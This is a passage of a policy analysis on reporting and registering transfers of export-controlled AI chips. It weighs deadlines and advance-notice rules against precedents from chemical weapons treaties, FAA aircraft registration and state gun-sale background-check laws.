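A workable rule would probably use all three. The buyer would sign a declaration, the seller would attach the register extracts and name whoever paid, and BIS would investigate a sample. BIS should start with buyers whose owners are newly formed or whose purchases are far larger than their past business. Megaspeed met both conditions in 2024, when its owner was months old and its assets grew about ninetyfold. BIS could exempt companies listed on major stock exchanges, which already have to disclose their large shareholders.

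Honest investors may have good reasons to object to disclosure. Some fear kidnapping or extortion, and others come from countries whose governments punish people for investing abroad. The EU's highest court took such concerns seriously in 2022, when it struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of beneficial owners. But it left the authorities' access in place. BIS's registry would be confidential by law and would cover only people behind large purchases of one type of equipment.

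Confidentiality does not prevent theft, and a stolen ownership file would harm individuals more than a stolen list of serial numbers would. BIS could reduce the damage by collecting a country of residence instead of a home address, and by deleting people's details some years after their companies dispose of their last chips. Foreign investors would still have to trust an American agency that may share the file with intelligence officers. Some would refuse, and they could rent computing power from a company that had disclosed its owners.

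## Setting the deadline before or after the transfer

Under draft section 743.7, a company would have to report a transfer to BIS by the last day of the following month. A company that transfers 150 servers on 1 July would have until 31 August, which is 61 days, while one that transfers them on 31 July would have the same due date and only 31 days. The main text of Grunewald and Fist's paper instead describes a report "within a month". The draft form also includes questions about when the transaction is "expected" to begin and end, which would make more sense in a notice filed before the transfer.

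The draft doesn't define when a transfer takes place. If servers leave Singapore on 31 July and reach Johor on 1 August, the report is due on 31 August if departure counts as the transfer and on 30 September if arrival does.

The three-month threshold makes the deadline even harder to apply. A company that sells 60 servers on 10 January and 60 more on 20 March passes 100 only with the second sale, after the deadline for reporting the first. BIS would presumably accept a single report of both by 30 April, but that is 110 days after the January sale. A final rule should specify which date the deadline runs from and how to treat earlier sales when a later one takes the total past the limit.

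### One resale under five deadlines

In the fictitious sale used earlier, 150 servers leave Singapore on 3 March and arrive in Johor on 10 March. Suppose the buyer is a smuggler who sends them on to China on 31 March and reports nothing, while the seller is honest but always files its report on the last permitted day. BIS's November 2026 rule would normally require a licence for this sale, but the timing would be the same in a country where the rule doesn't require one.

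| Deadline for the seller | Report due | Where the servers are | What BIS can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before departure | 1 February | With the seller | Check the buyer and stop the sale |
| Day of departure | 3 March | On the way to Johor | Inspect them on arrival |
| Five days after departure | 8 March | On the way to Johor | Inspect them on arrival, at two days' notice |
| 30 days after departure | 2 April | On the way to China | Ask other governments to intercept them |
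| Last day of the following month | 30 April | Probably in China | Investigate the buyer |

A next-day deadline, like the one for radioactive sources, would be nearly as good as notice on the day.

BIS could not itself stop a lorry in Singapore, but it could tell the seller that the sale needs a licence or ask the Singaporean authorities to detain the goods. BIS would also struggle to inspect the servers on arrival because it has so few officers in Asia, though it could ask the data centre's operator to scan the serial numbers.

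The draft allows as long as two months after a transfer to report it, and by then the servers are probably beyond recovery. Grunewald and Fist found that smugglers' lead times in 2024 were only weeks. They also write that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. A report that late would still help BIS identify the buyer and block its next purchase, but it would rarely help recover the first shipment.

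Earlier notice might not have stopped the 2,400 H100s from reaching China through Malaysia either, because the broker had prepared the shell company for scrutiny. An official with 30 days to check the buyer might have found nothing wrong, and an inspector at the delivery would have seen the GPUs in place, since there was no physical evidence of diversion until they left. BIS could have stopped the sale only by learning who owned the shell company or who was paying, and it would have needed a second visit some weeks after delivery to catch the diversion.

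### Malaysia's 30-day notice

Malaysia introduced a narrow advance-notice requirement for AI chips in July 2025. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement from the Malaysian trade ministry, announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of these chips now needed a permit. But the legal basis it gave was section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, which requires 30 days' notice only from people who know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that an item will be misused or used for a "restricted activity".

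The Act defines a restricted activity as supporting weapons of mass destruction or dealing with someone engaged in such work. The law firm Rahmat Lim's article *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter who neither knows of nor suspects a restricted activity doesn't have to give notice. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips* describes the trigger in the same way. Rahmat Lim added in August 2025 that the ministry might still demand notice in every case.

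An exporter who must give notice emails a form to the Strategic Trade Secretariat, which decides whether a permit is needed. If one is, the exporter must get it before shipping. The rule covers chips leaving or passing through Malaysia, so a sale between two firms in Johor would not require notice.

The trigger is poorly suited to chip smuggling. A smuggler supplying a Chinese company that trains chatbots could argue that no weapons are involved. Someone who knows that the chips are for a weapons programme is unlikely to tell the government a month ahead. The rule probably has more effect on honest freight companies and distributors, which now have a legal reason to refuse a suspicious order.

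### The notice step for some AI chips

BIS already requires advance notice for some AI chips, under a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). A licence exception lets an exporter ship without a licence if it meets set conditions. NAC applies to exports and reexports to China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. It excludes data-centre chips as powerful as the H100.

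Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules in force in December 2025, the exporter must file at least 25 days before shipping. On the 25th day, BIS's online tracking system shows whether the exporter may use the exception or must apply for a licence. If the exporter may use the exception, the system issues a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in its customs filing.

One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same end user, up to a stated quantity and value. The exporter can base those figures on estimated future sales and file before it has a firm order, but it needs a purchase order before each shipment.

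BIS has made the form longer. The November 2024 version, BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, required the chip's performance and evidence of how its maker designed and marketed it. By December 2025, exporters also had to give the chip's memory bandwidth, list the end user's approvals over the past 12 months and say whether the chips would go into a computing cluster. If so, they had to state the cluster's total computing power and whether outsiders would use it. These questions are about what the buyer is building, which matters more for deciding whether to allow an export than for recording where the chips went.

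BIS split the exception in two in April 2024, and the other half, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notice. By December 2025, ACA covered the same types of chip going to most of the rest of the world. BIS was therefore already using a mixed rule, in which the half that applied depended on the destination and where the buyer was headquartered.

### Chemical weapons and the saxitoxin exception

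The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the sending and receiving governments to notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body, at least 30 days before every international transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical. Schedule 1 lists chemicals such as sarin that have been used as weapons or could be, and that have few peaceful uses.

American exporters of Schedule 1 chemicals must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, which leaves the government 15 days to pass the notice on. BIS then tells the exporter the earliest date on which it may ship. The exporter must also apply separately for a licence, as BIS's *Advance notification and annual report of all exports of Schedule 1 chemicals* explains. By 13 February each year, the exporter must report its actual exports from the previous year.

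That last step would be worth copying, because some planned sales fall through. If BIS updated the chip registry when it received an advance notice, a cancelled sale would leave the servers listed under a company that never received them. The NRC had a similar problem with reports of shipments that never happened. BIS should therefore update the registry only after the seller reports the departure and the buyer confirms receipt. The seller could also add the serial numbers at departure, since it may not know a month ahead which servers it will pack.

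The treaty originally made governments notify the OPCW 30 days before transferring any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical. This was awkward for laboratories whose tests use tiny quantities of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison that builds up in shellfish. Since 31 October 1999, according to the OPCW's official text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, governments have been able to transfer 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes without the 30-day wait, but they must still notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer.

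American exporters still have to file slightly earlier than that, at least three days before shipping. BIS (2018) updated the saxitoxin provisions in its export regulations effective April 2018, more than 18 years after the treaty changed. The eCFR sets the same 45-day and three-day deadlines for imports.

The exception covers only a tiny amount of one substance for one kind of purpose. A chip rule could make a similar exception for repairs, letting a few named servers go to the manufacturer without a wait but still requiring notice of the shipment. Exempting every small shipment would be riskier, because a smuggler can combine several into a large cluster.

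### Sales of arms companies

American companies that make or export arms must register with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. A registered company must give 60 days' notice before selling ownership or control of all or part of itself to a foreign buyer. It must report other changes, such as a new address, director or owner, within five days after they happen. Lexaris' *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters* reproduces the current regulation. A State Department notice in the Federal Register (2024) indicates that a foreign takeover can require both the 60-day notice and the five-day report.

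The 60 days give the department time to decide whether to use its powers over the company's export licences. Even after giving notice, the company must still get any approval it needs before it shares weapons or technical data with the buyer. After a merger, the new company must also list the licences it wants to keep using, and it has a strong reason to file because any licences it leaves out become invalid.

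This would be a good model for the takeovers that draft section 743.7 covers vaguely. If a foreign investor wanted to buy a cloud company with thousands of controlled servers, BIS could require 60 days' notice. Buying a company usually takes months anyway, so the notice period could run while the lawyers and lenders worked. But a sale of used servers may take only a week or two to arrange, so a 60-day wait would account for most of the time the sale took.

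### How a notice differs from a licence

Unlike a licence requirement, a notice with a waiting period lets the transfer go ahead when the period ends unless BIS objects. If BIS is short of staff, a licence requirement delays honest sellers, while a waiting period may let a bad sale go ahead before anyone has read the notice. A licence also gives BIS more control after approval, because BIS can suspend or revoke the licence under the procedures in its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

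Under the existing rules, a "notice" can mean quite different things. A Malaysian notice can lead to a permit requirement, and the chemical notice is required in addition to a licence. NAC is close to a fast licence, since the exporter fills in parts of the licence application form and cannot ship without a confirmation number.

Under NAC, an exporter can't ship just because no official has replied. The 25-day clock also stops if government funding lapses, so in a shutdown the exporter has to wait rather than ship goods that nobody has checked. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, so a notice filed just before it could have taken 68 days to clear.

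The chemical rules have allowed approval by default in one case, that of new Schedule 1 production facilities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), such a facility counted as approved unless BIS objected within 30 days of receiving its first declaration. This was fairly safe because the rules provided for an initial inspection within 200 days, and the facility would still be there when inspectors arrived. Servers that BIS released by mistake might be in China before anyone could inspect them.

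So silence should count as consent only when BIS could still correct a mistake. That might be true of a sale to an established cloud company whose data centre BIS has already inspected. A sale to a newly formed buyer should need explicit approval, because the buyer could disappear with the servers. BIS would need a deadline for deciding, or the notice requirement would amount to a licence requirement. It could have 30 days and one extension, after which it would have to either require a licence or allow the sale. For both kinds of sale, the seller should get a dated receipt to prove that it filed a complete notice, and clearance should not protect anyone who lied in the notice.

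### When waiting does more harm than good

Delay can hurt both sides of a legitimate sale. A lender may not release the money until the servers arrive, and its offer may expire before then. The seller has to store equipment that is losing value, and the buyer may already be paying for an empty data hall. Both sides could avoid much of this by filing while they negotiate, as NAC allows. But a company that is selling servers because it urgently needs cash may not be able to wait a month.

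Owners should be able to send broken servers for repair without waiting. Under an advance-notice rule that used the draft's definition of a location change, they could have to wait a month. BIS already uses a simpler method for some temporary exports. News organisations that take equipment from the United States to certain heavily restricted countries, such as Cuba, email BIS a packing list with the destination and the expected dates of departure and return. BIS may then check that the equipment came back. The owner of a broken server could send a similar email on the day it left, and BIS could ask questions if it had not returned by the expected date.

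The same goes for emergencies. An owner whose data hall is flooding needs to move the servers first and report the new address afterwards, perhaps within two business days. A lender should be able to repossess servers at once, because a borrower that expects to lose them may hide them. The lender should then report the repossession promptly and give notice before reselling the servers. Smugglers could invent floods and repairs, but each false claim would give BIS an address to visit or a return date to check.

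How much delay is acceptable depends partly on how often a waiting period would stop a diversion. Nobody has good figures for this, but suppose, to use invented rates, that one in 50 large transfers is a diversion and that BIS recognises half of these in advance. For each diversion it stops, 98 honest transfers have to wait. If BIS could narrow the rule to a group in which one in ten transfers is a diversion, and still recognised half of them, the number would fall to 18. The acceptable delay therefore also depends on which transfers have to wait.

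### A mixed rule

BIS could reserve advance notice for the large transfers most likely to end in diversion and ask for prompt reports of the others:

| Transfer | When to file |
|---|---|
| Large sale or lease to a buyer BIS has not checked | 30 days before, with a positive answer needed |
| Large sale or lease to a buyer BIS has checked | On the day of departure |
| Foreign takeover of a company with a large number of chips | 60 days before and within five days after |
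| Repair or test | On the day of departure, with a return date |
| Emergency move or repossession | Within two business days after |
| Transfer below the threshold | In the yearly stock statement |

The seller would have to know which row applied before shipping, so the rows should be divided by facts it can look up. For example, it could look up whether BIS has checked a buyer if the registry shows this. If the rule depended on whether the seller had suspicions, as Malaysia's does, a careless or dishonest seller could decide that it had none.

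A list of risky countries is also easy to apply, but smugglers can move to a country that isn't on it. BIS's November 2026 rule already requires licences for most buyers in five countries, so a waiting period would help most in the countries smugglers might try next. Requiring advance notice for unchecked buyers everywhere would cover those countries before BIS had evidence of smuggling there.

Even if BIS added up a group's purchases to catch split orders, a smuggler could pass the check with an honest first order and then divert the second. BIS should therefore limit each clearance to a stated quantity, as NAC does, and require a new notice when a buyer wants much more than before.

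The biggest obstacle to requiring reports before a transfer is a shortage of staff. BIS can handle reports filed after a transfer within its existing budget, because nobody has to respond to them by a particular day. A waiting period is useful only if someone reads the notices before it ends. BIS could start with a high threshold, so that only the largest sales to unchecked buyers had to wait, and lower it as it hired more people.

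Advance notices would also be attractive to thieves, since each would show when and where a valuable shipment would travel. BIS could ask for only the approximate week of departure in the first notice and leave the exact date and route for the later report.

Reporting on the day the chips leave requires no waiting period and no decision from BIS. The seller already has the details it must report when it ships them. Even if BIS can't afford to review sales in advance, it has little reason to let sellers wait up to 61 days to report.

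## What aircraft registration shows about ownership records

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) keeps a registry of roughly 300,000 aircraft and their owners. Owners must tell the FAA when they sell, export or scrap an aircraft, which is close to what a transfer-reporting rule would require of chip owners. Aircraft owners also have a stronger reason to comply than chip owners would, because an unregistered aircraft cannot legally fly. Even so, about a third of the FAA's records were unreliable by 2010.

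### How an aircraft changes hands

Suppose a flying school in Ohio sells a small aeroplane to a dentist in Texas. Part 47 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA's *Aircraft Registration*, sets out the procedure. The school signs a bill of sale, and its registration ends when ownership passes. The school has 21 days from then to notify the FAA. If its certificate is on paper, the school fills in the back and returns it. If the certificate is electronic, the school can send an email instead.

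An aircraft buyer sends the FAA an application, the bill of sale and $5, and can then fly within the United States with a copy of the application on board. This temporary authority lasts until the FAA issues or refuses a certificate. An application does not grant it if it arrives more than 12 months after the first application following the sale, so successive buyers cannot keep an aircraft flying on a series of unfinished applications. If nobody applies, the FAA cancels the aircraft's registration number six months after it first learns of the sale.

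If the school had sold the aeroplane to a broker who resold it to the dentist without registering it, the dentist would need to supply bills of sale for both sales. A buyer with a good reason for not having the papers can offer a sworn statement and other evidence instead.

An owner who scraps an aircraft has 21 days to report it, as does a former owner when another country registers the aircraft. The eCFR's *Registration required* states that an aircraft cannot be on the American registry and a foreign one at once. The FAA requires proof that any foreign registration has ended before it registers an import, so the importer has a reason to make sure the old record is closed. Malaysia has no national chip registry, so a chip buyer there would not have this reason to press the seller to close the old record.

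The FAA registers an aircraft to whoever appears from the papers to be its owner, but under federal law that registration is not evidence of ownership when ownership is in dispute. A buyer who is paying in instalments can register as the owner before getting full title. BIS could take the same approach with chips, because it needs to know whom to ask about a server and does not need to settle who owns it. The rule should state that registration is not evidence in ownership disputes, or a thief could use a registry entry to support a claim to stolen servers.

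### How a third of the records went bad

The FAA relied on owners to report changes, and many did not. Some buyers never registered their aircraft, and some owners never reported that they had scrapped an aircraft or changed address. In *Re-Registration and Renewal of Aircraft Registration* (2010), the FAA estimated that about a third of its 357,000 records were inaccurate. The registry listed about 17,000 aircraft as sold that had gone more than six months without a new registered owner.

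The FAA had already tried requiring regular reports from owners, every year from 1970 to 1978 and, from 1980, whenever three years passed without certain activity on the record. It could revoke the registration of anyone who failed to reply. But many forms came back undeliverable or not at all, and many revocation orders were undeliverable too. The FAA kept those aircraft in the registry because a new owner might still be flying one, and it did not want to give the same number to a second aircraft. Eventually it told owners they didn't need to return the three-year form if nothing had changed, so a missing reply could mean either that the record was correct or that the owner had died.

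Some people who commented on the 2010 rule wanted the FAA to enforce the old reports with fines or cancellations. The FAA replied that it already had those powers. It decided to make registration expire instead. Every owner had to re-register by the end of 2013 and then renew at regular intervals. The FAA compared three intervals with the existing system:

| System | Projected share of records with errors | Cost over 20 years |
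|---|---|---|
| No expiry, report every three years | 36.5% | $8.4 million |
| Renewal every seven years | 21.7% | $7.5 million |
| Renewal every five years | 12.5% | $13.8 million |
| Renewal every three years | 5.7% | $29.9 million |

It chose three years, at a cost of a little over $4 per aircraft per year.

The registry shrank from 360,055 aircraft in 2010 to 286,989 at the end of 2020, mainly because of re-registration, according to the Federal Register (2022). The FAA had therefore been listing tens of thousands of aircraft that nobody claimed. The drop does not show how accurate the remaining records were, and the 5.7 percent was only a projection. In 2018, about 9 percent of owners' addresses still did not match a valid postal address, partly because of how the FAA entered and checked them.

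### The move to seven years

In 2018, Congress told the FAA to extend registration to seven years for noncommercial private aircraft. The FAA extended it for all aircraft, because its records do not distinguish commercial from noncommercial use and the same aircraft can be used for both. The change took effect on 23 January 2023, according to the Federal Register.

The FAA estimated that owners would save time worth about $560,000 a year. It did not estimate the cost of less accurate records, although it had projected in 2010 that a seven-year system would have nearly four times the error rate of a three-year one. The FAA also gained the power to make an owner re-register early, but only after it finds a mistake in the record.

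The effect on accuracy will take time to appear. The FAA extended existing certificates as well as new ones, so those issued in 2019 do not expire until 2026.

### What the fraud review found

Renewal can remove records that owners have abandoned, but it does little about owners who lie. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined that problem in *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020). It searched more than 1,200 publications and reports for cases and studied six in depth. It also compared registry data with postal records, sanctions lists and accident reports to look for five warning signs, such as an address in a country associated with money laundering.

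More than 17,000 registrations had at least one warning sign, and about 140 had three or more. Many of these registrations were probably honest, since one warning sign was the use of a legal but opaque ownership structure, so the figures do not measure fraud. GAO also chose its six cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how common such frauds are.

The review is more convincing about the FAA's procedures. The FAA checked that forms were complete and that the bills of sale agreed with one another, but it did not verify the applicant's identity, ownership or address. In one case, it registered an aircraft to a company whose two members were a victim of identity theft and "John Doe". The registration lasted about a year.

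In another case, an aircraft broker forged signatures on applications and bills of sale for more than 20 aircraft he did not own. The FAA registered them to him, and he used the certificates to get a $3 million bank loan. One of the real owners could not fly for two years. A chip registry that accepted a buyer's papers without checking with the recorded owner would be open to the same fraud, which is another reason to require reports from both the buyer and the seller.

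Shell companies made owners harder to find. GAO counted about 2,300 aircraft registered to likely shell companies in 2018. It also confirmed that more than 3,220 registrations used the address of a single registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers for other companies. After one American-registered aircraft crashed abroad, the FAA could not reach its owner. The owner had used a registered agent's address, and the agent had refused the FAA's letters.

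About 3,300 aircraft belonged to trusts set up mainly for foreign owners. In general, only American citizens, permanent residents and certain companies can register an aircraft. A foreigner can lawfully avoid this restriction by transferring title to an American trustee, often a bank, which becomes the registered owner. The foreigner can keep all the benefit of the aircraft, but foreigners together cannot have more than 25 percent of the power to direct or remove the trustee.

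GAO traced one such trust to a company in the British Virgin Islands with a post office box in Switzerland. Its signatories had not printed their names, and their signatures were illegible. A similar trust could hold servers in Singapore for an investor in China. A chip report should therefore name both the trustee and the people who benefit from the trust.

The FAA agreed with all 15 of GAO's recommendations but has been slow to carry them out. GAO told the Senate in April 2024 that 12 were still open. The following month, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to act on most of them. By December 2025, the FAA had completed four, according to GAO. It had assessed the risk of fraud, written a strategy and made its scanned files searchable.

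In December 2022 the FAA launched an online system that uses an outside service to check applicants' details, but it had yet to make the system the official record. It was still considering rules to collect more information about owners and to raise the registration fee. The fee has been $5 since 1964, so taxpayers have covered part of the cost of processing applications, and little money has been available for checking them.

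### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

The biggest difference between aircraft and chips is that a chip works without registration. An aircraft needs registration to get an airworthiness certificate, and it needs both to operate, so even criminals tend to file something. In a case linked to the Sinaloa drug cartel, an American company registered an aircraft on behalf of ineligible foreign owners. The government later took the aircraft, partly because the registration was fraudulent. A chip smuggler who files nothing can still sell a working chip, and investigators have no false form to use as evidence.

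Aircraft are also easier to check than servers. Each aircraft has its registration number painted on the outside, and it has to land somewhere. The FAA developed a system that combines registry data with radar to show the registration status of every aircraft on a filed flight plan. A server stays inside a locked building, and an inspector may need permission to see the label with its serial number.

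Maintenance gives aircraft owners another reason to stay in contact with the FAA and manufacturers, which use the registry to send them safety notices. Mechanics also need an aircraft's maintenance records. Server owners keep maintenance records too, but a server can legally run without them.

Lenders care about aircraft records because the FAA records both an aircraft's owner and the loans secured on it. For most commercial-sized aircraft, lenders can also register their claims in an international registry under a treaty called the Cape Town Convention, and a registered claim outranks one registered later or not at all. Lenders finance chips as well, but no comparable government registry lists claims against individual chips by serial number.

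Chips also wear out faster than aircraft. At the 5 percent annual failure rate in the 2023 CNAS paper, about 30 percent of a batch would fail within seven years, the FAA's current renewal period. If a chip registry used the same period, unreported failures could make nearly a third of its records wrong, even without any unreported sales.

Together, these differences suggest that a chip registry would become inaccurate faster than the aircraft registry did, unless BIS gave owners other reasons to keep it correct.

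### Renewal

Renewal would be the easiest feature to copy. BIS could treat the yearly stock statement as a renewal and mark any chip missing from it as "unconfirmed". BIS would have to let owners renew all their chips at once. The FAA estimates that renewing one aircraft's registration takes 30 minutes, and at that rate renewing a million chips separately would take 500,000 hours.

An unconfirmed chip would keep running, so the "unconfirmed" label needs to have some consequence for the owner. BIS could refuse to record a sale of the chip until the owner explained the missing statement, and it could inspect owners with many unconfirmed chips first. It would also need working contact details for owners and enough staff to follow up on missing statements. The FAA's experience suggests that BIS should send reminders before the deadline and keep the serial numbers of expired records, since the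 chips may still be in use.

### Lien records

A lien is a lender's claim on property that secures a loan. In the United States, lenders usually make liens on business equipment public by filing a notice under the borrower's name, so someone who buys a server after several resales may not know which former owner to search for. A registry organised by serial number would solve this and give lenders a reason to insist that borrowers keep it accurate.

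For this to work, a recorded claim would have to take priority over an unrecorded one. BIS has no power to set that rule, so Congress would have to change the law for American loans, and foreign courts would still apply their own laws. The Cape Town Convention has an aircraft protocol, and governments could negotiate one for chips, but that would probably take years.

Lien records also need to be open to buyers and lenders, whereas chip transfer reports would be confidential. BIS could extend the limited serial-number search for buyers of used servers to show whether a lender has a claim. Alternatively, it could leave liens to a private registry and share only serial numbers with it, though neither option would affect smugglers who pay cash.

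### Warranty and software support

Nvidia and the server builders could refuse warranty repairs unless the customer was the chip's registered owner. They would need access to the registry, sales contracts that made repairs conditional on registration, and a way to pass those terms on to later buyers. BIS would have to require this of every manufacturer, or customers might favour the ones with looser checks.

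Losing free replacement would be a modest threat. With a 5 percent annual failure rate and a price of $25,000 per H100, it would cost an owner about $1,250 per chip each year on average, and nothing once the warranty expired. Buyers in China who knowingly bought smuggled chips presumably did not expect Nvidia to replace them. The rule would matter more to honest buyers of used servers, who would want the seller to file before they paid.

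Making software support depend on registration could affect chips for longer. Nvidia could give updates and technical help only to registered owners, after using a chip's cryptographic identity to confirm which chip it was. But the old software would keep working, and one registered customer could pass an update to many unregistered ones.

A chip that stopped working unless its maker regularly renewed its permission to run would be the closest equivalent to an aircraft that cannot legally fly. But failures would be far more dangerous than in aircraft registration, because a clerical error could shut down a data centre, and an attacker who gained control of the permission system could shut down many. Foreign governments would have good reason to distrust it.

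Even the milder versions need protection against mistakes. A buyer should get temporary access to repairs and updates the day it files, just as the dentist could fly with a copy of the application. BIS should also ask the recorded owner to confirm a sale before transferring the warranty. Otherwise, a fraud like the aircraft broker's could cut off an honest company's support.

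## Sales between private parties without a licensed dealer

BIS can watch Nvidia, the server builders and their authorised distributors fairly closely, but when one small firm sells used servers containing controlled accelerators to another, neither may ever have dealt with BIS. Private gun sales have a similar gap. In much of the United States, someone who buys a gun from a private owner deals with no authority, whereas an aircraft buyer has to deal with the FAA whoever the seller is. American states have tried several ways of closing the gap for guns, with mixed results.

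### How private gun sales escape the check

Anyone in the business of selling guns needs a federal licence. The customer fills in a form, and the dealer passes the details to the FBI by telephone or online. The FBI looks for anything that bars the customer from owning a gun, such as a felony conviction. The check normally takes minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, and the sale can go ahead if the FBI has not finished after three business days. The dealer keeps the form and a record of the sale.

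Federal law does not require a private owner who occasionally sells a gun to run a background check or keep a record of the sale. The seller must not knowingly sell to someone barred from having a gun, but does not have to ask whether the buyer is barred. When police find a gun at a crime scene, they can use its serial number to trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer and then to the first buyer. If that buyer sold it privately, the records often end there, much as they do for a chip that its first owner has resold.

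A federal rule of April 2024 required more people who sell guns for profit to get licences, but genuinely private sales remained exempt. *Background Checks on All Gun Sales*, by Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, lists 22 states that require a background check or a permit for handgun purchases.

### How many buyers skip the check

*Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks* (Miller, Hepburn and Azrael, 2017) reports a 2015 survey of 1,613 American gun owners. Of those who had acquired their latest gun in the previous two years, 22 percent reported no background check. The figure was 50 percent among those who had bought it privately in that period. The survey counted showing a gun licence or permit as a check.

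The same researchers used a 2019 survey to compare states again, and *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime* gives the newer figures:

| Survey | Private buyers with no check, in states that require one | Private buyers with no check, in other states |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 26% | 57% |
| 2019 | About 40% | 75% |

The 2015 figures are rough because only some of the 1,613 owners had recently bought privately. The 95 percent confidence interval for states with a law runs from 5 to 47 percent, so the rise to 40 percent may not be real. Still, both surveys found that unchecked sales were less common in states with a law, but that many buyers there skipped the check.

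Owners can also misremember. *Firearm transactions and background checks in Missouri, USA in 2020* (Weigend Vargas, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 44 percent of transactions involved no check, based on 361 respondents. Even at licensed dealers, which must make sure a check happens, the figure was 18.5 percent. Some dealers may have broken the law, but some customers probably forgot a check that took a few minutes, or never noticed it. If so, surveys like these overstate the share of transactions without a check.

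### What happened when states extended the check

Delaware and Colorado extended background checks to private gun sales in July 2013, and Washington did so in December 2014. If people had obeyed, the number of checks should have risen. It rose by 22 to 34 percent in Delaware, depending on the type of gun, but did not rise overall in Colorado or Washington. These results come from comparing each state with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier trends had matched its own.

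*Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies* (Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute, 2019) later followed Washington for two more years and added Oregon, counting only handgun checks. Oregon's checks were 18 percent above the forecast. Only 2 of the 27 comparison states departed from their own forecasts by as much, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. Washington's checks were 4 percent above the forecast, and 9 of 28 comparison states had departures at least that large.

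The simplest explanation for Washington and Colorado is that many private sellers ignored the law. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues add that private sales may be a bigger share of the market in some states than in others, that police may enforce the law differently, and that sellers may take years to adapt. In Washington, private sales accounted for 1.3 percent of checks in the law's first year and 4.8 percent in the last year studied. Nationally, surveys suggest that people get 28 to 43 percent of guns from sources other than licensed dealers, according to *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026). Some of those guns are gifts or inheritances, but the difference still suggests that many private sales in Washington went unchecked.

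Charbonneau and colleagues also looked for an effect on armed robberies and gun assaults in five states up to 2020, but could not distinguish any change from ordinary variation. The number of checks is a better guide for a chip rule than the number of crimes, because a transfer report can help BIS only if someone files it.

### Dealers, permits and theft reports

California requires private gun sales to go through a licensed dealer. The buyer and seller take the gun to the dealer together. The dealer submits the buyer's details, holds the gun for a ten-day waiting period and records the sale. The law dates from 1991, but compliance is probably still incomplete. Charbonneau and colleagues report that, across the states that require background checks, 22 percent of gun owners in the 2019 survey had got their latest gun without one.

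One reason may be that sellers are unlikely to be prosecuted. *Factors that may influence uptake of private party background checks* examined the 19 states with such laws in 2019, and prosecution records from five states and New York City. The typical maximum penalty was a $5,000 fine and 12 months in prison, but prosecutions were extremely rare. Instructions for making a legal private sale were easy to find, but few included anything meant to persuade people to follow the law.

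The sellers who comply may also be the ones who worry the authorities least. *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime* found that, in California-style records, buyers whose private purchases went through the system were 17 percent less likely than retail customers to be arrested later for a violent gun crime, after adjustment for criminal history and other factors. The paper describes this as unsurprising, because these buyers had gone out of their way to obey the law. A chip registry would have the same bias toward law-abiding people. Honest resale reports would still help, since each one reduces the number of chips BIS has to account for.

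Some states instead make the buyer get a permit before buying a gun. The seller then only has to look at the permit, and the authorities have already met the buyer. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared 48 states and found lower gun homicide rates where the law required permits, but not where it required only universal background checks. States with permits may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own. Studies of states that changed their laws provide stronger evidence, and Charbonneau and colleagues cite several in which homicides fell after a state introduced permits or rose after it abolished them. None of these studies measures how many private sellers ask to see the permit.

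A duty to report lost or stolen guns addresses a different problem, which is that an owner can sell a gun to a criminal and later claim it was stolen. About 1.4 percent of gun owners had a gun stolen over five years, according to the Harvard Injury Control Research Center (2026), so most owners never have to use the rule. *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households* reports a 2019 survey in which 64 percent of gun owners in states with this duty knew about it. That figure doesn't show how many theft victims filed a report, but an owner who has never heard of the duty will comply only by chance. BIS could expect the same problem with a small reseller in Jakarta that has never read an American regulation, so it could require sellers to print the reporting duty on every invoice.

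### How far the comparison goes

The United States had about 265 million privately owned guns in 2015, according to a study reported by Medical Xpress (2017), and almost any adult might sell one. Far fewer organisations own controlled accelerators. Most are companies with accounts, lawyers and insurance, and a single server costs more than most people's gun collections. A company that ignores a reporting rule also leaves evidence in its books, while a private gun seller usually leaves no such record. These differences should make compliance higher for chips than for guns.

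Chip resellers also have a stronger motive to break the rules than private gun sellers do, because supplying a smuggler can earn a great deal of money, while skipping a background check mostly saves time. State gun laws apply to everyone in the state, but many chip resales take place between foreign companies in countries where BIS has no police powers.

### Large owners and small sellers

Resales may be a limited concern because a few companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's notes on its ownership data. These companies could report from their existing inventories. They will also supply much of the used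 market when they replace their current chips, so a rule that made them sell only to buyers BIS had checked would cover the first resale of a large share of used chips.

Gun ownership is also concentrated, with 3 percent of the population owning half of all guns, but those owners still number in the millions. Five companies are few enough for BIS to know each one well.

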